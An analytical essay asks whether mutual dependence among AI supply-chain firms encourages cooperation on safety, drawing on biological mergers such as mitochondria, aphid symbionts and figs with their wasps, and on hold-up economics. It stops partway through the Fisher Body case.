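# Mutual dependence in the AI supply chain and whether it leads firms to cooperate on safety

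## Two kinds of evolutionary merger and the firms that make AI possible

The companies behind advanced artificial intelligence are unusually dependent on one another. A company that trains AI models usually rents computing power from a cloud provider. The cloud provider buys chips from a designer, the designer hires a manufacturer to make them, and the manufacturer cannot work without machines from another supplier. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, define the AI supply chain as the network of actors that contribute to developing and deploying AI. They attribute its structure to specialisation, which makes organisations more efficient at their own part of the work but reliant on others for the rest.

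A few times in the history of life, organisms of different kinds, each able to do something the other could not, also came to need each other so completely that they now live and die as one. The complex cell, which makes up every animal and plant, began as a partnership between two microbes. Mutual need seems to have helped keep such partners from exploiting each other. Does it do the same among AI companies? If so, do they cooperate on safety, such as by testing models before release or holding back dangerous ones, or only on business?

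### Fraternal and egalitarian transitions

Biologists call a merger of this sort an evolutionary transition in individuality. Organisms that could once reproduce alone become parts of a larger organism and can reproduce only through it. The evolutionary biologist David Queller, in the lecture slides *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, reproduces a table from 1997 that sorts these transitions into two kinds. Its main rows are these:

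| | Fraternal | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Cells in an animal, insects in a colony | Nucleus and organelles in a complex cell, genes in chromosomes |
| Units | Like, exchangeable | Unlike, not exchangeable |
| Initial advantage | Economies of scale | Division of labour |
| Reproductive division of labour | Yes | No |
| Control of conflict | Kinship | Mutual dependence |

In a fraternal transition, cells divide and stay together. They are near-copies and so interchangeable, and the first gain is size, since a clump is harder for a predator to swallow. Specialisation comes later and goes furthest in reproduction, which is left to egg and sperm cells. Evolution can favour skin cells that leave no descendants in the next generation because the egg carries the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, altruism spreads when rB − C > 0, where C is the reproduction the helper loses, B is the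 reproduction the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related. Among cells descended from one fertilised egg, r is close to 1, so there is little evolutionary conflict between them.

Between a host and a microbe of another species, r is zero, so kinship gives neither any reason to sacrifice itself. They benefit from merging because they have what *Evolutionary Connectionism* calls "complementary functions", meaning that one partner supplies what the other lacks. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) point out in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* that different species can be specialists before they meet, whereas members of a single species would divide up the work only after forming a group. The term "egalitarian" means only that each partner goes on reproducing, not that they have equal power. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, notes that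 one of the two microbes that formed the complex cell gave rise to its control centre, while the other lost most of its genes and became a power supply.

Mutual dependence is then the only remaining restraint on conflict, because a partner that damages the other also damages its own supply of something it cannot live without. The comparison with companies depends entirely on this row of the table, and the claim in that row is less certain than it looks.

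West and colleagues count a transition as complete only when the partners cannot reproduce apart and have so little conflict that the group behaves like a single organism. They treat these as separate conditions because one sometimes occurs without the other. Social aphids, for example, have little conflict but can manage without each other. *Melipona* bees fight even though they depend on each other. In one species about 16% of females develop into queens, far more than a colony can use, and according to Queller's slides the workers behead nearly all of them within a day. The bees show that dependence does not guarantee peace, but because bees in a colony are relatives, they are not direct evidence against the egalitarian column. For partners of different species, West and colleagues put more weight on how a microbe gets from one host to the next. They also say that nobody has a formal theory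 of what removes conflict in these cases. Dependence may be partly a result of peace, since partners with little to fight over can safely specialise until neither can leave.

Biologists disagree about what counts as an egalitarian transition. *The first major transition* (2026) describes such transitions as very common because it counts every mutually beneficial symbiosis as one. West and colleagues would exclude, for example, beans and the nitrogen-fixing bacteria in their roots, because the plant can grow without the bacteria and cheating strains persist. Under the looser definition, almost any satisfactory relationship between a company and its supplier would qualify, so the comparison would be true but useless. The stricter definition at least sets conditions that firms could fail to meet.

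### One chip, from machine to model

Follow a single AI chip through the supply chain.

The AI supply chain starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto discs of silicon. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the main builder of these machines for advanced chips. The machines go to foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs. The leading foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan; Samsung and Intel also run foundries. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the chips and write the software for programming them, but leave the manufacturing to foundries. Cloud providers (the largest are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud) buy the finished chips, install thousands of them together in data centres, and rent out the computing power. AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI rent it to train models and then run them for paying customers.

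Chips flow down this chain and money flows back up it, so suppliers and customers depend on each other. A developer has no product without chips, and a chip designer is left with expensive stock it can't sell if its customers stop building data centres. How evenly two firms depend on each other varies from pair to pair.

The five-layer sequence leaves out many organisations and the links between them. Cen and colleagues used more than 13,000 public documents to map about 9,700 organisations, including data suppliers, investors, universities and regulators. The map omits private deals and is most detailed around the big model developers. They describe it as a network because many organisations hold several positions at once and some links run in circles, as when one company invests in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a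 cloud and trains models. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, observes that a company can be supplier, investor and competitor to the same customer. These overlapping roles complicate the biological comparison, which begins with partners that are different from each other.

### The hypothesis

The idea being tested is that if mutual dependence controls conflict between unlike organisms, it might also control conflict between unlike firms. For example, a foundry and a chip designer that cannot do without each other would refrain from exploiting each other, even when one had the chance. This restraint might extend to safety, in which case mutually dependent firms would press one another to act more safely, or give up profit for the sake of safety, and would keep doing so once it became expensive.

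The first part stays fairly close to the biology, but the second goes well beyond it, because Queller's table concerns what partners do to each other, while AI safety is mostly about harm to people outside the partnership. The theory of transitions gives no reason to expect that partners who cooperate with each other will avoid harming outsiders. A lion's cells, for example, cooperate almost perfectly, and the lion still kills zebras.

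So the second part needs an extra link, some way for harm to outsiders to come back and hurt the partners. One plausible link is that a serious accident with one developer's model might bring in laws that cut every supplier's sales, giving a chip designer a selfish reason to care how its customers test their models. But mutual dependence could also plausibly make firms take less responsibility for safety. Cen and colleagues warn that when many organisations jointly produce and deploy a system, responsibility for it becomes fragmented. The specialisation that makes the firms need each other also lets them shift responsibility. A chip maker can regard safety as the developer's job, and the developer can regard misuse as the job of whoever built the application.

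### From cells to companies

The best-known recent application of the theory to AI concerns people, not firms. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have argued that humans and AI could one day become a single evolutionary individual. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary, *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they point to early signs such as people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions, and they imagine a future in which humans provide reproduction and energy while AI serves as the informational hub. Their main example, according to the Santa Fe Institute's brief, *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual*, is the origin of the complex cell. Both summaries present the idea as a possibility, not a finding, and neither discusses dependence between firms, such as a chip designer's reliance on a foundry.

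Economists and management writers have borrowed from biology for decades, though mostly from areas other than the theory of transitions. Moore (1993), in *Predators and Prey*, called the web of companies around a product a "business ecosystem", in which firms both cooperate and compete; Apple's included Motorola and Sony as suppliers. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, treated firms as vehicles that carry habits and routines, somewhat as bodies carry genes. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, comes closer to the theory of transitions, dividing the change in an organisation's average performance into one part from selection between groups and another from selection within them, and likening the emergence of the corporation to that of many-celled organisms. But that comparison belongs in the fraternal column of Queller's table, and it concerns relations within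 an organisation more than those between a company and its suppliers.

*Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour* does draw on the egalitarian kind of merger, but it applies the idea to individuals in a society. It compares specialised, interdependent people to the partners in the first complex cells because both cooperated without being kin. The nearest match for companies comes from the trade press. PMLive describes life-science firms that deliberately leave a capability essential to their business to "symbiont partners" with very different assets. This fits the egalitarian pattern, but PMLive offers it as strategic advice. None of these works tests whether dependence between supplier and customer suppresses conflict or makes anybody safer. For the AI supply chain, the egalitarian transition is therefore an analogy to be tested, not an established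 theory.

Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, makes a good argument that the theory of transitions does not carry over to human societies, because societies do not reproduce. Nejad Kourki distinguishes three ways to succeed in evolution, which are lasting, growing and leaving offspring. Only leaving offspring builds the intricate adaptations of a true organism, because selection can then act on many slightly different descendants and preserve the better ones. Societies mostly last and grow, and Nejad Kourki quotes the philosopher Kim Sterelny's remark that "large trees are not thereby fitter for having more cells".

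The same objection applies to firms. Nvidia has grown enormously and has not left a litter of little Nvidias, each inheriting a bond with TSMC. Rainey agrees that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. (He adds that AI might change this. If a company's routines and accumulated knowledge sat in a portable AI system, somebody could copy the system into a new setting, where it would recruit new staff and produce a recognisable descendant. That would be a merger of a business with its AI, though, and would do nothing to join a business to its supplier.)

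More of the analogy survives without reproduction than one might expect, because some organisms also depend on each other without reproducing as a unit. Fig trees need a particular wasp to pollinate them, and the wasp needs the fig to complete its development, yet each produces its own young. *The Evolution of Dependence and Cohesion in Incipient Endosymbioses* (Athreya, Czuppon and Gokhale, 2025) separates how far two partners need each other from how far they reproduce together. In its mathematical model of a host and a microbe, the more a partner invests in the joint life, the more slowly it grows alone. The joint organism's growth rate is proportional to the *product* of both partners' investments in needing each other and in sticking together, so it does not grow if either partner invests nothing. When all these traits evolve together, mutual dependence arises faster than joint reproduction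 in the early stages. In some versions of the model, one or both never become complete.

The relationship between a chip designer and a foundry could therefore at most resemble the one between figs and the wasps that pollinate them. West and colleagues report that partners that find each other anew each generation, including pollinators, more often rely on sanctions, meaning that they reward a cooperative partner or punish a cheating one. In the biological cases most like companies, dependence alone does not seem to prevent conflict.

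Firms also differ from organisms in other ways that matter at least as much. They choose their partners deliberately and can anticipate dependence, whereas natural selection has no foresight. As West and colleagues note, a host evolves ways of controlling its microbes only if these benefit it immediately, not because they will make the microbes more cooperative later. A cloud company that expects to depend too heavily on a supplier in ten years can start designing its own chips now, but it can also negotiate a contract that protects both sides, so foresight can help cooperation as well as hinder it. Firms can also reverse a specialisation, which a microbe that has lost the relevant genes usually cannot. Finally, one firm can buy another, but a purchase does not show that the two had stopped exploiting each other beforehand, and separately owned companies may be more tightly bound than many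 divisions of a conglomerate. Integration here therefore means that partners survive or fail together and have largely suppressed the conflict between them, regardless of who owns them.

Nejad Kourki suggests that models of aligned interests, including game-theoretic ones, may suit human groups better than the full theory of transitions does. That seems right for firms too. The part of the biology worth applying to them is a set of conditions to check.

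### Five questions for every case

Each relationship between AI companies can be put to the same five questions.

1. *Does each side do what the other cannot?* If a cloud provider also trains its own models, the AI developer renting its computers is partly a customer and partly a rival. The egalitarian pattern needs the functions to be complementary.

2. *Could either side replace the other, how fast, and at what cost?* The answer separates obligate dependence, where a firm cannot continue its main business without its partner, from the facultative kind, where the partner is merely useful. It is often lopsided, and it changes with the time allowed: a supplier that nobody can replace this year may be quite replaceable in five. What a firm would earn if the relationship ended (economists call this its outside option) also affects who can dictate terms to whom.

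3. *Do their fortunes rise and fall together?* This is the nearest thing firms have to reproducing as a unit. Needing a supplier is not the same as wanting it to prosper, since a buyer may do very well out of a supplier that is desperate for orders. Shareholdings and long contracts can tie the two results more closely.

4. *What stops exploitation?* It could be dependence itself. It could also be a contract, a rival supplier, or a government. One firm may have spent heavily on equipment that is worth little outside the relationship, which gives its partner an opening to demand better terms, a move known as hold-up. If only a court order prevents that, dependence deserves little of the credit.

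5. *Did the tie change conduct on safety?* A joint statement is weak evidence, because it costs almost nothing. Better evidence would be something a firm did, or refrained from doing, at real expense, and that traces to its partner and not to the law, public pressure or a policy it already had. The change need not be for the better. A company that earns money on every chip sold has an obvious reason to resist a slowdown, and may pass that reluctance on to the developers that depend on it.

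## Bacteria that became parts of their hosts

The clearest egalitarian mergers involve bacteria that moved into other organisms and stayed. One became the mitochondrion, which releases energy from food in almost every animal, plant and fungal cell. Another, *Buchnera*, lives inside aphids and makes nutrients that their diet lacks. In both cases, partners with different abilities came to reproduce together and became unable to live apart. Firms also have different abilities and often need each other, but they do not reproduce together, so how well the comparison applies to them depends on which of these features prevents conflict between partners.

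### The mitochondrion

Well over a billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside an archaeon, a different kind of microbe. Nobody knows exactly what the two first exchanged. One group of theories starts with syntrophy, in which one microbe lives on substances that another gives off. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* likens this to life in biofilms, slimy layers of mixed microbes in which species come to rely on one another's products. It adds that biofilms contain many more than two species and that cheats are bound to arise in them. The bacterium eventually supplied a way of using oxygen to get much more energy from food, while the host provided food molecules and a protected place to live.

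The ancestors of mitochondria once lived freely, as Fisher, Henry and colleagues note in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (2017). At some stage they began to divide inside their hosts and pass into the hosts' daughter cells. They now passed only from parent to offspring, which biologists call vertical transmission. (In horizontal transmission, hosts pick up microbes from their surroundings or from unrelated hosts.) A bacterium that can infect new hosts may leave more descendants by multiplying fast, even if this weakens its current host. Once it can no longer infect new hosts, it leaves descendants only if its host reproduces.

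A bacterium living inside a cell does not need to find food or survive in the open, and the one that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes. Some disappeared, and others moved into the host's genome. *Bacterial Genes in the Aphid Genome* (Nikoh, McCutcheon and colleagues, 2010) gives this transfer as part of the reason organelles have such small genomes. Human mitochondria keep 37 genes, only 13 of which carry instructions for proteins. Nearly all the proteins a mitochondrion needs are therefore made from genes in the cell's nucleus, and it cannot reproduce outside the cell.

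It is hard to say when separation became impossible. In a framework that Bourke (2023) reviews in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, the biologist Koos Boomsma dates the new organism from when the host had irreversibly enclosed the bacterium and the two reproduced together. On that view, most of the gene loss could have come later. Even this merger can end, though. West and colleagues report that some parasites of humans have lost their mitochondria.

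### *Buchnera* in aphids

Aphids drink phloem sap, the fluid in a plant's veins. The sap is rich in carbohydrates but short of essential amino acids, the protein building blocks that animals cannot make, as *Host-specific co-evolution likely driven by diet in Buchnera aphidicola* explains. The bacterium *Buchnera* makes them for the aphid. In exchange, the aphid provides other amino acids and basic compounds that *Buchnera* can no longer produce, according to *Multimodal dynamic response of the Buchnera aphidicola pLeu plasmid*. The same paper dates the start of the partnership to between 80 and 150 million years ago.

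The bacteria live in specialised aphid cells, and mothers pass them to their young. *Aphids acquired symbiotic genes via lateral gene transfer* describes this as the only route of transmission since the first infection. This inheritance also affected the bacterium's genes. *Buchnera* reproduces asexually in small, isolated populations, where a slightly harmful mutation can take over by chance, and its mutations tend to delete DNA rather than add it. *Chance and necessity in the genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria of insects* attributes the shrinking of the genome to this combination.

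Most *Buchnera* strains now have between 400 and 600 genes, against more than 4,000 in *Escherichia coli*, a free-living relative. One strain has just 362 genes that code for proteins. *Featured Organism* (2001) reports that the lost abilities include fermentation, several ways of repairing DNA, and making the phospholipids that form the bacterium's own membrane. *Buchnera* has also lost many of the genes that regulate its growth and division, and *Effect of Host Genotype on Symbiont Titer in the Aphid—Buchnera Symbiosis* infers that the aphid largely controls how many bacteria it carries. *The frontier between cell and organelle* points out that the surviving genes include those for making the nutrients the host needs.

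Aphids and the bacterium *Buchnera* can no longer reproduce without each other. *Buchnera* does not multiply outside the special aphid cells that house it, and an aphid without *Buchnera* grows slowly and is sterile. Nikoh and colleagues found no transfer of working genes from *Buchnera* to the aphid, so the two became mutually dependent without it, unlike the mitochondrion's ancestor and its host.

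Gene loss can also go far enough to let in a competitor. In the ancestor of one group of aphids, *Buchnera* lost the ability to make the vitamin riboflavin. The aphids still needed the vitamin, but another bacterium could supply it, and one settled in alongside *Buchnera*. The aphids now need both. *Insect-bacteria parallel evolution in multiple-co-obligate-aphid association* found that *Buchnera*'s family tree still matches that of the aphids, which is evidence that it has kept its place.

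### A comparison of 106 partnerships

Two famous cases are too few to show whether shared inheritance generally goes with dependence, so Fisher and colleagues collected published experiments in which researchers had removed beneficial bacteria from a host and recorded how it fared. The collection has 378 measurements from 84 studies, covering 106 partnerships between 58 kinds of bacteria and 89 host species, including insects, worms, molluscs, plants and fungi.

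Their measure of dependence is the percentage of fitness that a host loses along with its bacteria:

dependence = 100 × (fitness with bacteria − fitness without) / fitness with bacteria

Fitness here means whatever the original experiment recorded, such as number of offspring, survival or body size. A host that does not miss its bacteria scores 0, and one that cannot survive or breed without them scores 100. The averages were as follows:

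| Bacteria removed | Average loss of host fitness |
|---|---|
| Passed from parent to offspring | 52% |
| Picked up from the surroundings or other hosts | 21% |
| Supplying nutrients | 43% |
| Defending against enemies | 28% |
| Supplying nutrients, passed from parent to offspring | 61% |
| Supplying nutrients, picked up from elsewhere | 19% |

Supplying food makes a bacterium much more important to its host when the host inherits it. Among inherited bacteria, losing a nutrient supplier harmed the host about three times as much as losing a defender. Fisher and colleagues suggest this is because hosts need nutrients in every generation but defence only when enemies are present.

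The estimated gaps are large but uncertain. After allowing for similarities between related bacteria, the estimated gap between inherited and acquired bacteria was 37 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval (the range that contains 95% of the probability under the model) ran from a gap of 68 points to one of 8 points in the opposite direction. Under the paper's rule, a result is significant only if this range excludes zero and a second statistic, similar to a p-value, is below 0.05. The main results for transmission and function meet only the second condition. For transmission, the range does exclude zero in two checks, one that used only counts of offspring and allowed for the hosts' family relationships, and another that reclassified two bacteria that fathers may also pass on. The link with inheritance is therefore probably real. The evidence for a link with function is weaker,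 partly because the plotted comparison has only seven defensive partnerships and partly because experimenters have to guess how many enemies a host would naturally face.

Inherited bacteria clearly have smaller genomes than acquired ones. Fisher and colleagues also report that, among inherited bacteria, those with the smallest genomes have the most dependent hosts. The evidence for this second claim is weak. The plots show only 12 inherited and 10 acquired partnerships, every range includes zero, the two groups do not differ significantly, and the text and the figure caption disagree about which slope belongs to which group.

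In the 54 partnerships with known dates, age made no detectable difference to how much hosts depended on their bacteria. Hosts were also not significantly more dependent on bacteria living inside their cells than on those living outside them. The rule about inheritance has clear exceptions. The giant tubeworm *Riftia* picks up its bacteria from the sea in every generation, yet cannot live without them. Aphids reliably pass on a bacterium called *Regiella*, but suffer no appreciable loss when researchers remove it.

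Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot establish causes. They think vertical transmission promotes dependence by keeping the same two lineages together long enough to adapt to each other. But causation could also run the other way, since a host that already needs a bacterium will leave more surviving young if it passes the bacterium on. The study also measures only what the host loses when the two are separated, not what the bacterium would lose or whether either partner exploits the other. It is therefore good evidence about where dependence is found, but hardly any evidence that dependence makes partners cooperate.

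### How dependence arises without cooperation

An organism can become dependent without benefiting from the dependence itself. One route is the chance deletion of genes, as in *Buchnera*. *The Black Queen Hypothesis* (Morris, Lenski and Zinser, 2012) proposes another for free-living microbes, whose populations are so large that chance has little influence.

The main example of the Black Queen hypothesis is *Prochlorococcus*, one of the most abundant photosynthetic organisms in the ocean. Sunlight produces enough hydrogen peroxide in seawater to kill a pure culture of *Prochlorococcus* within a few hours, and the organism has no gene for the main enzyme that destroys peroxide. It survives because its neighbours break down peroxide to protect themselves. Peroxide passes easily through cell membranes, so a cell that clears its own interior also clears the water around it. The enzyme contains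 a lot of iron, and lacking it reduces the iron each *Prochlorococcus* cell needs by about 0.2%. The hypothesis is named after the queen of spades in the card game Hearts, which every player tries to avoid but somebody must hold.

Morris and colleagues write the benefit of losing a gene as

B = (Q_A − Q_M) / Q_A

where Q_A is the amount of a scarce resource that the ancestor needs to build a cell and Q_M is the amount that the mutant needs. For a mutant that cannot survive without the function, the cost is

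C = (k_M − k) / k_M

where k_M is the level of the function needed for full growth and k is the level that the mutant gets, mostly from its neighbours. The mutant spreads when B is greater than C. If the neighbours supply everything it needs, then k equals k_M, the cost is zero and any saving at all is enough. With a saving of 0.2% and one cell division a day, Morris and colleagues calculate that the mutant would make up 99% of the world's *Prochlorococcus* in under 125 years. Afterwards it cannot do without the neighbours. It gained 0.2% from dropping the gene and nothing from needing them.

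The neighbours are not cooperating either. Hesse and O'Brien (2024), in *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities*, call a trait cooperative only if it evolved at least partly because it helps the recipient. In an example they borrow, dung beetles depend on elephant dung, but elephants did not evolve to produce it for them. *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* reports that other photosynthetic plankton also help to remove the peroxide, even though they are rivals of Prochlorococcus.

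Such dependence does not always evolve easily. In *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities*, Ramesh, Fara and colleagues (2026) placed *E. coli* mutants that could not make one amino acid among normal cells, at about one mutant in ten. The normal cells doubled in about an hour, but the mutants took about three because too little of the amino acid leaked out. Mutants also did worse next to other mutants, which used up the same small supply. When the researchers added the amino acid to the liquid, the mutants doubled in 46 minutes and the normal cells in 50. In this setting, losing the ability to make the amino acid was an advantage only when it was plentiful, so dependence could evolve only if a plentiful source already existed.

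Some partnerships begin when one organism captures another. Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues (2019), in *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*, describe *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled organism that keeps green algae inside it. The algae give it sugar and receive nitrogen. In bright light the hosts grow faster with algae than without them, but the algae grow faster on their own at every level of light. The host limits their numbers and eventually digests or expels them if they stop producing sugar. The pattern looks similar in corals, whose algae double in about three days when free and in 70 to 100 days inside the coral.

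Sørensen and colleagues discuss a model by Law and Dieckmann of how such an arrangement can last. A free-living alga must use energy to defend itself against capture. If that defence takes enough energy, the alga may grow faster inside the host than outside, where the host would still hunt it, although it would do best if the host did not exist. Once hosts pass the algae to their offspring, escape becomes much harder. In economic terms, the host has made its partner's outside option worse. The result meets the usual definition of a mutualism, since each side does better than it would by leaving, and an observer who only counted fights would consider it peaceful.

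### Why figs and wasps remain separate

Many obligate partnerships do not meet West and colleagues' two conditions for a major transition, which are that the partners cannot reproduce apart and have hardly any conflict. Their explanation depends on how the benefits of helping return to the helper. One way is for the partners to stay together, so that a microbe that helps its host breed gets more hosts for its own descendants. This works best if all the microbes in the host are clones, because a strain that shares its host with other strains also benefits its competitors when it helps the host. The other way is through sanctions, but West and colleagues doubt that these suppress conflict enough for two species to become one organism. Larger gains from cooperating would not be enough either if conflict remained.

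Figs and fig wasps need each other but do not reproduce jointly. A fig is a hollow cluster of flowers. A female wasp crawls in, pollinates some of the flowers and lays eggs in others. According to *Metatranscriptome Analysis of Fig Flowers Provides Insights into Potential Mechanisms*, the arrangement is more than 80 million years old, which makes it roughly as old as the one between aphids and *Buchnera*.

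Fig trees and their wasps still compete over each flower. A flower can produce a seed, but if a wasp lays an egg in it, it feeds a larva instead. The tree needs both seeds and young wasps, which carry its pollen away. A wasp species needs future fig trees, but an individual wasp that leaves a few more seeds gains almost nothing, because any wasp alive years later can use the resulting trees. The young females fly to other trees and the seeds travel separately, so no wasp lineage is tied to the success of one tree's offspring.

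Several things keep the wasps from taking all the flowers, but it isn't clear that mutual need is one of them. Trees can drop fruit that only cheating wasps have visited, a sanction that *Foundress numbers and the timing of selective events* also reports in legumes and yuccas. Dunn, Segar and colleagues (2008), in *A Role for Parasites in Stabilising the Fig-Pollinator Mutualism*, found that parasitic wasps attacking from outside the fig endanger larvae in the outer flowers more than those in the inner ones. This gives pollinators a reason to lay in the inner flowers and leave the outer ones to make seeds. *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* reports that heat also helps, as do wasps getting in one another's way. Cheating still persists, and *Diversity and metabolic potentials of microbial communities* examines two fig species in which cheater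 wasps live alongside the pollinators.

### What suppresses the conflict

Complementary functions, obligate dependence and shared reproductive fate are only loosely connected, though comparisons between organisms and firms tend to merge them. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (Wilmsen and Kost, 2026) distinguishes obligate dependence from shared reproductive fate. In its scheme, partners can function as a single body, each doing something essential, and still evolve as separate lineages because they keep changing partners. To complete the transition to a new kind of individual, they must also form a single line of descent, as aphids and *Buchnera* do.

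| Partnership | Complementary functions | Obligate dependence | Shared reproduction | What limits conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cell and mitochondria | Yes | Both sides | Yes | Shared reproduction, inheritance from one parent |
| Aphid and *Buchnera* | Yes | Both sides | Yes | Shared reproduction, host control of numbers |
| *Paramecium* and algae | Yes | Varies by strain | Yes | Host control |
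| Fig and fig wasp | Yes | Both sides | No | Sanctions, parasites, crowding, heat |
| *Prochlorococcus* and its neighbours | Yes | One side | No | Little needed: the help is a by-product |

Complementary functions come closest to being a precondition, since partners with nothing to offer each other gain nothing by staying together. But some of the complementarity develops later. *Buchnera*'s ancestor could presumably make its own membrane, and it became a specialist partly by losing functions the aphid could provide.

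Obligate dependence looks mainly like a consequence of other processes, and can follow from long joint inheritance, chance gene deletions or a neighbour's free by-product. Figs and wasps have depended on each other for tens of millions of years and still conflict over flowers. This is a problem for Queller's table, which lists mutual dependence as what controls conflict in egalitarian transitions. Dependence does make leaving more harmful, which helps hold a merger together when the partners already share their offspring, but otherwise it may just leave one of them more exposed.

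Shared reproduction is the best candidate for what suppresses conflict. Besides the comparison of mitochondria with figs, there is some evidence from bacterial lineages that changed from parasites into helpful partners. West and colleagues cite research showing that this change tended to accompany the loss of horizontal transmission, though they call many of their ideas tentative. But a partnership can be stable without shared reproduction. Bobtail squid take up their luminous bacteria from the sea in each generation and eliminate the ones that fail to glow, and that arrangement has also lasted.

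Inheritance also aligns the interests of microbe and host only through the offspring that can pass the microbe on. Where only mothers transmit a microbe, *Extended genomes* notes that selection on it favours whatever increases the number of infected daughters. *Endosymbiosis* describes how *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that skews its hosts' offspring towards females, spread through a population of spider mites, and the mites evolved genes that reduced the bias. Such conflicts also occur within a single organism. Bourke explains that inheritance from one parent prevents some conflict between a cell's nucleus and its mitochondria, but West and colleagues point out that genes outside the nucleus can make a plant male-sterile, which benefits those genes at the plant's expense.

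If the biology carries over to firms, shareholdings and long contracts should restrain exploitation better than mutual dependence alone, but only in the matters they cover. For example, a supplier that owns shares in a customer gains when the share price rises, but this gives it no particular reason to care about harm that doesn't affect the price.

But dependence is more promising among firms than among figs and wasps, because a firm that ruins its only supplier suffers much of the harm itself and can see it coming. A wasp species depends on its fig species, but each wasp exploits only one of many trees, and other wasps suffer most of any damage. Firms should be most restrained where one buyer deals with one seller. Where several customers share a supplier, each can take a little too much and leave the others to suffer part of the damage.

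## What mutual dependence does to incentives

When a buyer and a seller have no one else to trade with, both lose heavily if they stop trading, so each can win large concessions by threatening to stop. Economists have studied this situation since the 1970s, mainly to explain why some companies buy their suppliers. They can explain fairly precisely when firms that need each other will treat each other well, but they have much less to say about whether those firms will protect anyone else.

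### Specific investment and hold-up

Firms often come to depend on each other only after they have signed a contract. Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, contrasts standard goods, which both sides can trade elsewhere, with goods that need special equipment or skills. Many suppliers may compete for the first order of specialized goods, but once the winner has built a plant for the customer, the plant is worth much less in any other use. The customer also depends on the supplier, since a supplier without such a plant would presumably charge more. Spending that loses most of its value outside one relationship is called specific investment. Williamson (2009), in his Nobel lecture *Transaction Cost Economics*, also counts skills that staff learn on the job and plants built in a particular place.

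Specific investment exposes a firm to hold-up. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give the example of a man who owns a printing press and leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Running the press costs him $1,500 a day and paying for it costs another $4,000, so he just breaks even. Once he has installed it, he could get only $1,000 a day by moving it elsewhere, but a second publisher nearby would pay up to $3,500 for the same service. The first publisher can therefore cut its payment almost to $3,500 and the owner will still do best to accept, losing nearly $2,000 a day to the publisher. Without a second publisher, he could lose up to $3,000 a day.

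The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper that misses an edition loses a lot of money, so the press owner can allege a breakdown and ask for a higher fee. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspaper publishers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't. A book can wait a few weeks, and a press anywhere in the country can print it.

Hold-up wastes resources as well as moving money from one firm to the other. A press owner who expects it will buy a less specialised press, or none, and a nervous publisher may pay for a standby press that it rarely uses. Williamson's 1979 paper adds that when circumstances change, a new arrangement might benefit both firms, but each will try to capture most of the gain. They may haggle at great expense, or neither may propose the arrangement.

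The same problem can arise with chips. A foundry that adds a production line for one chip designer is in the press owner's position, and a designer whose chips only that foundry can make is in the newspaper's. Each wants the relationship to survive and would like a larger share of the earnings.

### Contracts, future business and ownership

A long-term contract that fixes the price offers only partial protection, because no contract can cover everything and courts are slow. Klein and colleagues point out that even an illegal threat to remove the press may work, because a few days without it would cost the publisher so much.

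Firms rely heavily on the prospect of future business to deter cheating. A buyer can pay a supplier more than the going rate so that the supplier has something to lose. This works if the extra payments, discounted to their present value, are worth more than the supplier could gain by cheating. The relationship must also have no known last day. If it has one, the supplier loses nothing by cheating on that day, so the buyer expects it to cheat. The supplier then has nothing to lose by cheating the day before either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first day, so the arrangement fails from the start. A valuable reputation can prevent this, because cheating one customer may put off the others.

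Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, call informal agreements of this kind relational contracts, and work out when they hold:

total temptation to break the agreement ≤ (joint earnings if it continues − best joint earnings if it ends) / r

Here r is the interest rate per period, and earnings are per period. The formula adds the two firms' temptations because the firms can adjust the payments between them until neither wants to break the agreement. Better alternatives for the firms make the right-hand side smaller. Baker and colleagues show that even a mediocre alternative can make a better, cooperative arrangement impossible. This is probably the best support economics offers for the idea that mutual dependence controls conflict. It is more direct than the biological evidence, in which shared reproduction seemed to matter more than need.

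The third protection is for one firm to buy the other. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, treat ownership as the purchase of residual rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Losing these rights makes the supplier's managers less productive, so the purchase is worthwhile only if it raises the productivity of the buyer's management by more. Baker and colleagues find a similar trade-off: owning a supplier removes some temptations to break promises but creates others. For example, a company that doesn't pay a promised bonus to a division it owns still has the goods, whereas an independent supplier can refuse to hand them over if it isn't paid its bonus.

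Williamson said in his Nobel lecture that researchers had run more than 800 tests of this general approach by 2006, and that the results broadly supported it. But many of these tests are about which activities firms bring in-house, so they are only indirect evidence about how separate firms treat each other.

### The dispute over Fisher Body

The most famous example of hold-up is a story about car bodies, and a good deal of it is false.

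Early cars were mostly open. Fisher Body, in Detroit, made closed bodies for many manufacturers, including Ford. According to *The holdup game* (Brooks, 2020), General Motors agreed in 1919 to buy substantially all its bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. It also bought 60% of Fisher's shares, but put them in a trust for five years so that the Fisher brothers could keep control. In 1926 it bought the rest of the company.

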